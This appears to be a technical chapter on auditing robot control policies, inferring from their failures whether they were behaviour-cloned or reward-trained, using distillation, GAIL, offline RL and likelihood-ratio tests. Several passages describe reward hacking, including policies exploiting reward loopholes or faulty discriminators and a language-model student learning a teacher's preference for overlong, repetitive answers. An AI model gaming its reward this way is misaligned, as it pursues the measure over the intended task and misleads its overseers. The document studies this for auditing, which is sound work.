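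Running the clone many more times can also help show whether a behaviour is new. In *Many Ways to Succeed*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a cloned and a reward-tuned version of the π0 robot model up to 256 attempts at each of 32 starting situations. The reward-tuned version was far more likely to succeed within a few attempts, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts increased. The clone could therefore already solve many of these situations, though only rarely. A policy that succeeds in 2% of attempts will probably fail all of its first ten trials, but it has a 99% chance of at least one success in 256.

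In the same study, the rollouts as a whole became more alike during training, but the successful ones became more varied. Simple reweighting does not explain this, because reweighting whole rollouts leaves the mix of successful methods unchanged if the reward treats all successes equally. The increase in variety suggests that training also changed how the robot succeeded. It may have done so by making some of the clone's unreliable methods work more often, without discovering entirely new ones.

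*Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward fine-tuning often reduces a policy's different ways of doing a task to the one that earns the most reward. If demonstrators went around an obstacle on both sides, the clone may use both routes and the fine-tuned policy only one. A tester who has both checkpoints could treat the lost route as evidence of reward training. With only the final policy, the tester couldn't tell whether it lost a route in fine-tuning or was cloned from demonstrators who always went the same way.

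How much a policy can discover also depends on how the engineer cloned it. *TMRL* (2026) argues that cloning produces a narrow range of actions, which leaves too little variety for reward training to explore. Its remedy is to add varying amounts of noise to the policy's inputs during cloning, so the policy learns both to imitate precisely and to take a broader range of actions. During fine-tuning, the policy learns when to do each.

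The reward can also favour a faster version of a familiar movement. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, combined reward training with further cloning of the policy's own successful rollouts that were no longer than the longest expert demonstration. In a window-opening task, the ordinary clone raised the arm, lowered it and then moved forward to push. The fine-tuned arm went straight to the handle and needed nearly half as many steps. Because the method selected short rollouts, we can't tell from this shortcut what the task reward would have produced alone. Standard PPO also found shorter routes when it succeeded at this task, but it succeeded in only 28% of attempts, compared with 93% for the clone.

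### When fine-tuning fails altogether

In that study, standard PPO averaged 24% success over ten tasks and never succeeded at five of them, while policies cloned from ten demonstrations per task averaged 70%. When PPO also cloned successful rollouts, the average rose to 93%. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to instability in standard PPO. But standard PPO did not use the extra demonstrations, so some of its policies may never have found the reward.

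Training without a KL penalty can make such instability worse. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the method of Li, Zuo and colleagues did poorly on a robot shirt-folding task and that its training sometimes broke down numerically. The paper attributes this to the missing penalty. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the method does not officially support the type of policy used in that experiment.

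A policy that has lost its skills in this way may miss its target, wander or stop. These failures show no sign of the reward's influence, so the policy could easily be mistaken for a clone trained on too few demonstrations. If an auditor has the checkpoint from before reward training and it performs the task well, the later training must have caused the loss. If that checkpoint fails too, the reward training may have had no successes to reinforce.

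## Which training routes make the signatures change sides?

Fine-tuning a clone on reward applies both training signals to one policy. The signals can also mix when a policy copies another policy that learned from reward, or a demonstrator who was gaming some measure. An imitation method can turn demonstrations into a reward, and a cloning method can use reward to select which recorded actions to copy. In each case, the policy's failures may suggest the wrong training signal.

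### Copying a teacher that learned from reward

Distillation trains one policy, the student, to copy the actions of another, the teacher. Engineers often use it because a teacher learns more easily from information that the finished robot won't have. The teacher in *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which controls a legged robot, learns by PPO with such extra information. The student replaces that information with an estimate computed from the robot's recent history, and supervised training fits only the part of the network that makes this estimate. The rest of the student is the teacher's network, so neither "cloned" nor "reward-trained" fully describes the student.

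Distillation can pass a reward exploit on to a policy that never received the reward. A student trained on recordings of the Riverraid plane that stays at the start of the level would also learn to stay there. An observer who recognised the exploit would correctly infer that a survival reward played a part, but might wrongly conclude that the student was trained on it.

The student can also fail in ways that its teacher does not. Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, trained a simulated robot arm to defend its goal in air hockey. The teacher learned from a reward of 1 for a save, −1 for conceding a goal and 0.2 for first touching the puck. It saved 99.6% of shots when it could see the puck throughout. A student that learned only from the teacher's rollouts saved 67.1%. After one round of DAgger, with the teacher as the expert, a student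 with the same design and random seed saved 98.7%.

The weaker student therefore showed the usual gap between imitation and control, even though all its demonstrations came from a reward-trained policy. In an earlier run, a student's most unusual situations were about 17 times as far from the training data as the teacher's. The comparison between 67.1% and 98.7% uses one random seed, and DAgger also added data. The task had no known loophole, so the experiment doesn't test whether exploits carry over.

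Some of the failures in this study came from neither training signal. Fan and Obst hid the puck for up to 400 ms and included pairs of shots that looked identical when the puck disappeared but went to opposite sides of the goal. A policy without memory cannot tell such shots apart at that moment, whether it was cloned or trained on reward. On shots with the longest gaps, a memoryless cloned student saved 44.4% and a memoryless policy trained directly on reward saved 33.3%. These figures are not directly comparable because the networks and the sets of shots differed.

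### The student's practice matters more than the teacher's training

Distillation does not always involve reward. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by Cheating*, trained a driving teacher that could read the simulator's map, then a student that saw only camera images. The teacher was itself a clone of a hand-written autopilot. Both stages therefore used imitation, and yet the student's success depended enormously on how it learned from the teacher:

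| How the student learned | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Directly from the autopilot | 20% |
| From the teacher, in recorded situations | 16% |
| From the teacher, also in situations the student reached | 64% |
| From the teacher, in recorded situations, with labels for every possible command | 96% |
| From the teacher, with both additions | 100% |

The commands were to follow the lane, turn left, turn right or go straight. The teacher could give an action for each command in any situation, so the student also learned what to do if it suddenly had to turn right in the middle of a left turn. These extra labels helped even when the student did not practise. Both cars were clones, but a tester might suspect cloning in the one that completed 16% of its routes and reward training in the one that completed them all.

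*End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar system in which the teacher learned from reward, using PPO and an overhead view of the traffic. A camera-based student then learned from the teacher's labels. The student succeeded in 78% of attempts in dense traffic, in a new town and new weather.

The teacher's training should affect several of the signs a tester would look for. The teacher's reward penalised large steering changes, so the student had smooth steering to copy. Whenever the teacher's car got stuck, training also shifted the teacher's choices over the preceding ten seconds towards accelerating. A student that copies this teacher well should therefore restart after a stop more readily than the cars with the inertia problem. Zhang and colleagues also trained students to match the teacher's estimate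 of future reward, so these students learn something about the reward without receiving it.

How well a student policy matches its teacher in unfamiliar situations depends on whether the student or the teacher was in control when engineers gathered the data. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) compared the two approaches in 1,000 sampled environments. Students that learned in situations they had reached themselves matched their teachers better outside commonly visited situations than students that learned from the teacher's rollouts, and they needed about a third as many steps to recover the teacher's full performance.

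A student may also be too simple to copy its teacher. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues distilled reward-trained networks into roughly 40,000 small policies, such as decision trees and linear formulas (*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, 2025). The students almost always matched their teachers on simple control tasks, but on simulated robots and Atari games they fell short on average, even with the best distillation method tested. DAgger worked better than plain cloning in all of the paper's comparisons of the two.

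### When the copy is exact

A perfect copy leaves a tester with nothing to find. Let $h_t$ be everything a policy has observed and done up to step $t$. The probability of a rollout τ is

$$P(\tau)=p(o_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

The $p$ terms describe the environment and are the same for both policies. If teacher and student also give every action the same probability after every history that can occur in the test, each rollout is equally probable under both, and so is every failure, since a failure is a set of rollouts. The likelihood ratio between teacher and student is then exactly 1, however many rollouts are observed.

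A close copy is nearly as hard to detect. Suppose the student departs from the teacher's choice with probability at most ε per step in the situations the teacher reaches. By the first-disagreement argument used for cloning, at most a fraction $T\varepsilon$ of rollouts can differ. With 100 steps and an ε of one in 100,000, that is 0.1%. A tester who watches 100 rollouts has at least a 90% chance of seeing nothing the teacher would not have done.

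A tester is more likely to tell a student from its teacher in situations that the student's training didn't cover. With exact measurements and the longest gap in the puck's visibility, two of the air-hockey students had save rates of 98.1% and 96.8%. When Fan and Obst added errors of about 5 mm to the puck's measured position, the first student saved 98.5% and the second 92.9%. The teacher saved 96.0%, so a copy is not always more fragile than the original. In a later version of the simulator used in *Learning by Cheating*, the teacher and student cars both completed every empty-road route in familiar weather, but the student completed only 70% in new weather. The teacher used the map, so the road's appearance didn't affect it.

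An imperfect copy of a teacher that games its reward could show both signatures at once. A student trained on recordings of the boat that circles in the lagoon should collect points there as the teacher does. If it starts close to the finish line instead, it has no recordings to draw on and may drift into a wall, while the teacher has probably been there during its early training. A policy that exploits the reward skilfully on familiar paths but recovers poorly elsewhere would therefore suggest distillation. This is a prediction from the mechanism, and the experiments above did not test it.

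### Demonstrations that already game a measure

A cloned policy can learn gaming from human demonstrators as well as from a reward-trained teacher. Suppose a company pays the operators of a robot arm for every parcel a sensor registers, and some discover that waving a parcel past the sensor counts as a delivery. A policy cloned from their recordings would learn to wave parcels. A tester would see a reward exploit, even though the policy was trained only to match the operators' actions.

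Automatic selection of demonstrations can make this worse. For example, 40% of recordings might show real deliveries, 5% a parcel waved past the sensor, and 55% neither. If an engineer keeps only the recordings that the sensor counts as successful, waving rises from 5% of the recordings to 11% (5 out of 45). The sensor has then acted as a reward, even if everyone calls the method cloning. The same would happen if engineers trained a new policy to clone successful rollouts from the policy that learned to push a can next to a pot.

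Luo and colleagues' stacking experiment partly supports this route, because their clone learned the wrong-cube habit from its demonstrations before any reward training. But those demonstrators were not gaming a measure, so the case for it depends mainly on the mechanism.

Copying a trick is also different from pursuing the measure it exploits. If the company moves the sensor to the other side of the table, the clone will probably keep waving parcels at the old position. A policy trained on the sensor's count with the sensor in many positions should wave them at the new one. But a policy trained with the sensor always in one place could also keep waving there, for the same reason that the CoinRun policies ran past the coin, so the test separates clones from reward-trained policies only if the latter trained with varied sensor positions.

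### Imitation that runs on a reward

Some methods imitate a demonstrator by reinforcement learning. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, a second network called the discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's. The policy acts, and its reward is higher the more the discriminator takes it for the demonstrator. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, uses a version that compares only situations. If the demonstrator reaches a situation $s$ with frequency $\pi^*(s)$ and the policy with frequency $\pi(s)$, the best possible discriminator outputs

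$$D(s)=\frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(s)+\pi(s)},\qquad r(s)=-\ln\big(1-D(s)\big)$$

where $r$ is the policy's reward. A situation that the demonstrator reaches three times as often as the policy has a $D$ of 0.75 and earns 1.39. One that both reach equally often earns 0.69, and one that the demonstrator never reaches earns nothing.

The training objective for such a policy favours returning to the demonstrator's path after a slip, and the policy practises this in its own rollouts. Its small errors should therefore compound less than a plain clone's, although it learns from the same demonstrations. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) makes this argument for methods that fit whole trajectories instead of single actions.

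DeepMind's group tested the combination of GAIL and cloning in a simulated playroom, where one player gives an instruction and another carries it out. One simple task was to put a named object on a bed. GAIL without cloning did not learn the task. Plain cloning learned to put objects on the bed but seemed to pick them at random. Adding GAIL to cloning gave reasonable results. Extra training objectives that helped the network recognise objects and words improved plain cloning at least as much as adding GAIL did, and combining cloning, GAIL and these objectives worked best.

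The same pattern held in six scripted tests after training on a much larger collection of human games. The policies trained with both cloning and GAIL performed at least as well as the purely cloned ones when they acted, but were worse at predicting what people did in held-out recordings. Reinforcement learning would be expected to produce this combination of good closed-loop performance and poor agreement with recordings, but here it came from policies whose only reward was for resembling people. The group trained each version only twice and used the scripted tests to choose which policies to report. It did not measure whether small deviations grew or faded.

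### What the discriminator can miss

A policy that learns through a reward can also learn to exploit flaws in it. The discriminator may distinguish people from policies by an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a few pixels in one demonstration. DeepMind's group tried to prevent this by randomly cropping, rotating and distorting the images. The group reports anecdotally that policies tended to behave badly when the discriminator had stopped classifying unfamiliar recordings of people as human. Those policies may have been exploiting a faulty discriminator, but they could also have behaved badly because their reward had become uninformative.

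The reward formula can also encourage delay. When the policy is a perfect imitation, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere and every step earns 0.69. If placing an object ends the rollout, hovering with it for 30 more steps earns about 21 extra. A good discriminator would soon learn to reduce the reward for hovering longer than the demonstrators did, but until then training favours delay. Giving all rollouts the same length avoids the problem.

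Ho, Gupta and Ermon use a set of cost functions $\mathcal{C}$ in place of a discriminator, which makes the possible loophole easy to see. If $J_c(\pi)$ is a policy's expected total cost under the function $c$ and $\pi_E$ is the expert, training minimises

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\;\big[J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_E)\big]$$

If this maximum is zero or less, the policy does at least as well as the expert under every cost in the set, including the true cost if the set contains it. The guarantee does not cover costs outside the set. Suppose the set contains only multiples of a car's signed distance from the lane's centre, negative to the left and positive to the right. An expert who stays in the centre and a car that weaves 1 m to each side both have an average distance of 0, so their average costs are the same. Adding the squared distance to the set distinguishes them, because the average squared distance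 is 0 for the expert and positive for the weaving car.

A clearer case of a learner exploiting an imitation signal comes from language models. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies students that write their own answers and train on a signal from a teacher model. One teacher scored correct and shorter answers higher, and its student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points. Another teacher's signal favoured overlong, repetitive answers. Its student learned that preference faithfully but did not learn to reason like the teacher, and came to produce a narrow range of pathological answers. Training to resemble a teacher can therefore itself produce reward hacking, though the paper does not estimate how often this happens to robots.

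### When reward only selects what to copy

The simplest form of offline reinforcement learning is filtered cloning, which discards recordings with low reward and clones the rest. A related method gives each recorded action a weight:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(o,a)\,\log\pi(a\mid o)\big]$$

Without $Q$, this is the ordinary cloning objective. $Q(o,a)$ is the expected total future reward after taking action $a$ given observation $o$. Researchers call the method reward-weighted regression. The policy still learns to imitate the recorded actions, but the reward determines how much each example counts.

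Outcome-conditioned cloning looks even more like plain imitation. It labels each recorded action with an outcome that followed, then trains the policy to reproduce the action when asked for that outcome. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) shows that this amounts to averaging the behaviour recorded under all instructions, then giving more weight to actions that often led to the requested outcome. The second step improves the policy, but the first can make it worse. The method can also be equivalent to reward-weighted regression with a suitable choice of outcomes.

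An invented example shows how the averaging can do harm. A robot is told to open the left or the right drawer, each half the time, and reaches for the correct one in 90% of attempts. In 30% of attempts, its hand slips and opens the other drawer.

| Policy | Reaches for the correct drawer | Opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 90% | 66% |
| Outcome-conditioned, all recordings pooled | 70% | 58% |
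| Filtered, recordings for each instruction kept apart | 95% | 68% |
| Best possible | 100% | 70% |

In 30% of the recordings where the left drawer opened, the robot was reaching for the right one and slipped. The outcome-conditioned policy copies these lucky accidents as if they were good decisions. Filtering also keeps some of them, but far fewer, because the robot rarely reached for the wrong drawer on purpose. In an example by Eysenbach and colleagues, outcome-conditioned cloning lowers reward by about 13%. They also prove that repeating the procedure can make a policy steadily worse, and propose a change that guarantees improvement under certain assumptions.

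Like other offline policies, these can compound errors and pick up misleading cues much as clones do, so neither problem is good evidence that a policy was trained by plain cloning rather than by an offline method.

A policy that shows no gaming may still have been trained with a reward. If $Q$ is the same for every action in a given situation, weighting changes nothing and the result is indistinguishable from an ordinary clone. Even a bad reward may do little damage. Suppose recorded drivers stay in their lane 98% of the time and swerve 2% of the time, and a faulty reward makes swerving look twice as valuable. Weighted cloning raises the probability of swerving only to 3.9%. If training instead repeated the weighting on new recordings collected from the policy after each update, with swerving still looking twice as valuable, ten rounds would raise the probability to about 95%.

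Training on a fixed set of recordings limits how much a faulty reward can distort a policy. An exploit that nobody recorded, such as parking the plane in Riverraid, gets no weight. Offline methods that also estimate the value of unrecorded actions are less protected, because they may overestimate the value of such an action and choose it.

### Reward-trained policies that drift on real robots

A reward-trained policy can also show compounding errors if the machine it controls responds differently from its training simulator. The policy has practised recovering from mistakes, but the corrections it learned are suited to the simulator.

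Suppose a simulated robot carries out each command immediately. If it is 1 mm off its path, the best correction is a movement of 1 mm back, which removes the error in one step. On the real robot, the command takes effect two steps late. The policy keeps seeing the old deviation and keeps correcting it, so that

$$d_{t+1}=d_t-d_{t-2}$$

where $d_t$ is the deviation at step $t$. An initial error of 1 mm has become 2 mm on the opposite side after five steps, 4 mm after ten, and 14 mm after nineteen. Such a delay is realistic. Fan and Obst note that real robots in an air-hockey competition had delays of tens of milliseconds, and two steps at their control rate last 40 ms.

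In a push test on the real robot, this reward-trained policy would look like a clone that never learned to recover. Repeating the push in the training simulator should distinguish it from a policy cloned from clean demonstrations, because the reward-trained policy should recover there and the clone should still have trouble. The auditor needs the original simulator, since another simulator, like the real robot, may differ from the dynamics the policy was trained on.

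Engineers can reduce the drift by varying the simulated robot's responses during training. A policy that estimates its conditions from recent history, like the legged student described above, can then adjust its corrections. If the real delay lies outside the range used in training, the estimate may be wrong and the drift may return.

### Routes and signatures

In the table, "measured" refers to an experiment of the kind named, and "expected" to an inference from how the training works.

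| Training route | Small errors grow | Acts on a misleading cue | Exploits a reward or the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a reward-trained teacher's rollouts | Expected; poor success in closed loop measured in air hockey | Expected, as in other clones | Expected if the teacher does |
| The same, with labels for the student's own situations | Expected to be rarer; near-teacher success measured in air hockey | Expected if the teacher does | Expected if the teacher does |
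| Cloning demonstrations that game a measure | Expected, as in other clones | Expected, as in other clones | Expected for the demonstrated trick |
| GAIL combined with cloning | Expected to be rarer; equal or better success than cloning measured in a playroom | Expected if the discriminator relies on the cue | Expected; a similar effect measured in language models |
| Offline learning from recorded rewards | Expected | Measured in Pong with a hidden opponent | Expected mainly for exploits in the recordings |
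| Reward training in a simulator, then use on a robot | Expected if the robot responds differently | Expected for regularities of the simulator | Expected to fail if the exploit needs a simulator bug |

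## How reliably do failures reveal the training signal?

If a tester knows how often each kind of policy fails a test, they can calculate how much a single failure changes the odds that a policy was cloned rather than reinforcement-learned. Liu and colleagues measured these failure rates on the plate task for a cloned and a reward-tuned version of the same robot model.

### What one failure is worth

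When the simulator moved the object during the rollout, the cloned arm failed in 71.4% of rollouts and the reward-tuned arm in 25.5%. The likelihood ratio for one failure is

$$\frac{0.714}{0.255}\approx 2.8$$

in favour of cloning. A tester who thought the two policies equally probable beforehand should now put the probability of cloning at 74%. A success counts too. Its ratio is 0.286/0.745, or 0.38, which would lower the probability of cloning from 50% to 28%.

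The table gives the same calculation for six of the conditions. A ratio above 1 favours cloning.

| Test | Cloned arm fails | Reward-tuned arm fails | Ratio for a failure | Ratio for a success | Trials needed for 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change from training | 21.9% | 6.2% | 3.5 | 0.83 | 35 |
| New starting pose | 66.1% | 20.3% | 3.3 | 0.43 | 9 |
| New wording of the instruction | 32.8% | 10.9% | 3.0 | 0.75 | 27 |
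| Object moved during the rollout | 71.4% | 25.5% | 2.8 | 0.38 | 10 |
| Strong texture over the whole image | 49.5% | 33.3% | 1.5 | 0.76 | 83 |
| Strong texture over object, plate and arm | 44.3% | 37.0% | 1.2 | 0.88 | 410 |

The last column shows roughly how many trials it takes to reach odds of 100 to 1 if the arm really is the cloned one. If the cloned arm fails with probability $p$ and the reward-tuned arm with probability $q$, each trial raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by an average of

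$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

and dividing log 100 by this number gives the number of trials. A failure in the unchanged setting has the highest ratio, but the cloned arm fails there only about one time in five, so the tester would wait a long time for one. The test with strong texture on the object, plate and arm is nearly useless for this purpose, since it would take hundreds of trials to learn what ten trials with a moved object can show.

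Suppose the arm fails seven of ten trials with a moved object. If the trials are independent, the ratios multiply:

$$\left(\frac{0.714}{0.255}\right)^{7}\left(\frac{0.286}{0.745}\right)^{3}\approx 76$$

The cloned arm produces exactly seven failures about 27% of the time, and the reward-tuned arm does so about 0.35% of the time. If cloning and reward tuning are equally likely beforehand, observing exactly seven failures raises the probability of cloning to 98.7%.

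### Why 76 is too high

That calculation applies only when a tester has one of two known arms and must identify which one it is. An auditor with a policy of unknown origin has no such pair to choose from, and the figure of 76 falls quickly as the range of alternatives widens.

One reason is that the reward-tuned arm was better at the task. The ratio of 3.5 in the unchanged setting can't reflect unfamiliar situations, because there were none beyond those the arm created itself. Suppose a weaker reward-tuned arm matched the clone's 78.1% success rate in ordinary rollouts and lost the same share of its success as the real one when the object moved. It would succeed in 62% of the moved-object trials. If the clone were compared with this weaker arm, seven failures in ten trials would give a ratio of about 8.

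The training route matters even more. In the 2026 repeat of the experiment, the better clone succeeded in 46% of rollouts after physical changes, while a policy that started as a full clone and then trained on reward for a million steps succeeded in 51%. Seven failures in ten such tests would therefore favour the clone over the second policy by a ratio of only about 1.4, despite the latter's extensive reward training.

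Policies made in the same general way also differ from one another, and this puts a limit on what more trials can achieve. Suppose, with invented shares, that 80% of cloned policies and 30% of reward-trained ones are fragile, failing 71.4% of moved-object trials, and that all the others fail 25.5%. Seven failures in ten are 76 times as probable for a fragile policy as for a robust one, so the likelihood ratio for cloning is

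$$\frac{0.8\times 76+0.2}{0.3\times 76+0.7}\approx 2.6$$

A thousand trials would settle whether the policy is fragile, but the likelihood ratio would still be at most 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. To get a higher ratio, the tester needs a different test that separates fragile clones from fragile reward-trained policies.

The trials may not be independent either. If the object always jumps to the same spot and the policy has little randomness, ten identical failures are no more informative than one and give a ratio of about 2.8. Varying the object, where it jumps and when it jumps makes the trials more informative.

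Finally, an auditor cannot use the study to estimate the rates for a drone or a different arm. The direction of the effect may well carry over, as similar hardware tests suggest, but the figure of 2.8 should not be expected to.

### A set of tests for a policy of unknown origin

No single failure is conclusive evidence of how a policy was trained, so a tester should look for situations where the two kinds of training would be expected to produce different behaviour, and write down the predictions before running anything. The first rollouts should be in conditions the policy handles well, to provide a baseline for every later result.

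| Test | Favours cloning | Favours reward training | What else could produce the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the task | Time off the path grows faster than the task | Time off the path grows in proportion to the task, or less | Either kind of policy fails to return if the task does not allow it; a clone recovers if its demonstrations included recoveries |
| Push the policy slightly off its path | The deviation grows | The policy returns | A reward-trained policy drifts if the machine differs from its simulator; a clone trained with DAgger returns |
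| Change a cue that the policy's own actions create | The policy repeats what it appears to have done before | The policy responds to the scene | A reward with harsh penalties teaches a policy to stay still; a clone that sees one image can't copy its past |
| Change what a suspected loophole pays | The policy keeps to a familiar routine | The policy changes its behaviour to suit the suspected reward | A demonstrator may have taught the trick; a reward-trained policy may never have met the changed case |
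| Compare with an earlier checkpoint | The new behaviour resembles newly added demonstrations | Outcomes grow in the order of their reward | Engineers may have selected the new demonstrations with the same reward |

For the length test, a tester might have the arm carry an object along a 50-step path and then a 100-step one. An arm that can't return to the path after drifting off should spend more than twice as long off the longer path as off the shorter one. But the second half of the longer path may be harder than the first, so the tester should also start some rollouts at its midpoint. If the arm does just as badly on the second half in those rollouts as in the full ones, the extra failures come from the path rather than from accumulated error.

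Pushing the gripper is a more direct test. The tester displaces it by about a centimetre in randomly chosen rollouts and records its distance from the path over the next twenty steps. The undisturbed rollouts show how much the arm wanders without a push. If the training simulator is available, the tester should repeat the pushes there, because a reward-trained arm may drift only on the real robot.

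The cue test should target traces of the policy's own behaviour, such as its recent speed, rather than regularities like the opponent's paddle in Pong, which either kind of training can teach a policy to use. For a car, the restart test described earlier is the simplest version.

Testing for a loophole takes more thought, because the tester usually has to guess which reward an engineer might plausibly have written. For the arm that waves parcels past a sensor, the tester can move the sensor or add a second one that is easier to reach. If the arm promptly uses the easier sensor, it is behaving as expected if it was trained on the sensor's count, and no demonstration of the old routine would have taught it to do so. The tester learns much less if the arm keeps waving at the old spot.

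An earlier checkpoint is the most valuable thing an auditor can ask for, because it allows a comparison between two versions of one policy. This removes most of the differences between policies that limited the ratio to 2.7 in the example above. Even an increase in a failure the clone already had, such as opening the wrong drawer, is then evidence about the training signal.

Multiplying the ratios from all five tests would exaggerate the evidence. Results with a new starting pose, a moved object, a push or a longer task all depend heavily on whether training covered recovery. On the plate task, one failure with a new pose and one with a moved object would give a combined ratio of 9 if the two were independent. If every policy that fails one of these tests also fails the other, the second failure adds no evidence and the ratio stays near 3. The cue and loophole tests depend on different mechanisms,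 so agreement between one of them and a recovery test is stronger evidence than agreement between two recovery tests.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Better tests cannot remove all of the ambiguity. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working backwards from behaviour to a reward that explains it. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) begins by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and there are always some. A policy π is optimal if, in every situation $s$, no action $a$ leads to more expected future reward than the one π chooses:

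$$Q(s,\pi(s))\;\ge\;Q(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

If every step of a task that never ends gives the same reward $c$, whatever the policy does, both sides equal $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the condition holds for every policy, including one that keeps an arm motionless or drives a car into a wall. Showing that some reward would explain a failure is therefore not evidence that the policy was trained by reinforcement learning.

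Collecting more data may not exclude such empty explanations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that several popular kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories, often leave more than one reward possible, even in unlimited amounts.

That ambiguity arises even if the observer knows how the policy turns a reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner, and allow it to be clumsy, biased or perverse. The observer then has to infer both the planner $p$ and the reward $R$ from the policy they produce, $p(R)=\pi$.

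For any policy and any reward, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π is enough. Their paper also constructs several pairs that fit any policy whatever. Applied to the car that waits on the slip road instead of merging, they look like this:

| How the car chooses its actions | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans well | Average speed of the traffic |
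| Plans as badly as possible | Minus the average speed |
| Waits, whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action it in fact takes, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action it in fact takes, 0 for any other |

Watching the car for longer does not help to choose between the pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy, and the pairs still fit it equally well.

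Preferring simple explanations probably would not lead an observer to the sensible pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Computing the policy from a pair takes only a few more instructions, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last three pairs in the table consist of little more than the policy and a short instruction, so they are about as simple as an explanation can get, and the sensible pair is probably more complex. The pair with both signs reversed is a worse problem, because it is about as simple as the sensible one but attributes the opposite goal to the car. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the argument depends on the choice of programming language, and they describe parts of it as semi-formal.

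An observer can resolve this ambiguity only by assuming something about the planner that the behaviour does not show. This is a serious obstacle to learning what a person values, but less of one for an auditor of control policies, because engineers use fairly few training algorithms and anyone can run them. The auditor can train policies with average speed as the reward and see whether they wait on slip roads, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt did. Nobody trains a policy with an algorithm designed to minimise reward, so the auditor can rule out the explanation that a policy is minimising its reward.

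The fourth pair in the table, which rewards the car for taking exactly the action it takes, is harder to dismiss. If those actions came from a demonstrator, this reward is for matching the demonstrator, which is close to what behaviour cloning optimises. A perfect clone therefore maximises a reward, and a description of its goals cannot show whether it was trained on that reward or on a set of recordings. The training signal is a fact about the policy's history, so inferring it requires assumptions about which histories are common.

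### Attempts to classify behaviour

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to decide whether a moving object is better described as pursuing a goal or as reacting mechanically. The test world is a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" chooses each move based only on what is in the cell in front of it and which way it last moved. An "agent" takes the best route to one of the balloons, with occasional errors. The program gives each description a prior probability of 50% and compares how well they predict the observed moves.

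The results agree with common sense. An object that runs in a small circle for 25 steps is more than 200 million times as probable under the device description. One that goes straight to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as probable under the agent description. An object that takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would be enough, is still classified as an agent. Random movement fits both descriptions badly and is classified as a device with a probability of 92%.

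None of these paths came from a trained policy, so the study does not show whether the method can tell how a policy was trained, and there is reason to doubt that it can. The boat that circles in a lagoon to hit targets learned from reward, but it would look like a device if the listed goals were ones like "reach the blue balloon". A clone of somebody who always walks straight to the magenta balloon would look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues call AlphaGo's policy network entirely reactive, but say it is easiest to describe by its goal of winning. The method measures which description is simpler given the goals on the list, so a good copy of purposeful behaviour would also look purposeful.

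A second line of work tests whether behaviour looks human. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) recorded seven people and two kinds of trained policy as they ran through a large video-game level to one of 16 possible destinations. They showed 60 judges pairs of videos and asked which was more likely to show a human. Half the judges compared people with a policy that received its position, the direction of the goal and a coarse depth image, and they picked the person 84% of the time. The other half compared people with a policy that had no depth image, and they picked the person 77% of the time.

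Devlin and colleagues also trained six classifiers to distinguish people from policies, as the judges had done. The classifiers were 58.3% to 85.0% accurate on new recordings, including those of three people whose play was not in the training data. The best two used only the player's position over time. If a classifier with 85% accuracy were equally accurate on people and policies, its output would have a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, making it stronger evidence than one failure in any of the plate-task tests.

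However, both policies learned by PPO from the same reward, and neither was a clone. The classifiers therefore separated people from reward-trained policies, not cloned policies from reward-trained ones. A good clone of the seven players might well have passed as human, and a clumsy one might have resembled neither the players nor the PPO policies.

Judges usually found the policy with the depth image more human than the other (78% of the time in one study and 62% in the other), although both policies had the same training signal. A visible difference in style can therefore come from what a policy observes. The classifiers did well with people but poorly at ranking the two policies as the judges did.

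Devlin and colleagues also describe work that comes closer to identifying a learning method. De Cothi and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to separate three kinds of artificial learner by a few features of their movement through a maze, of the sort an expert might choose. One learned by trial and error which moves lead to reward, one planned with a model of the maze, and one learned to predict which places it would visit. The team then applied the classifier to people and rats to see which learner each resembled. The classifier needed labelled examples of all three learners in the same kind of maze, and none of them learned by imitation. A similar classifier trained on labelled clones and reward-trained policies for a particular task might work quite well, at least on policies produced by the same training procedures.

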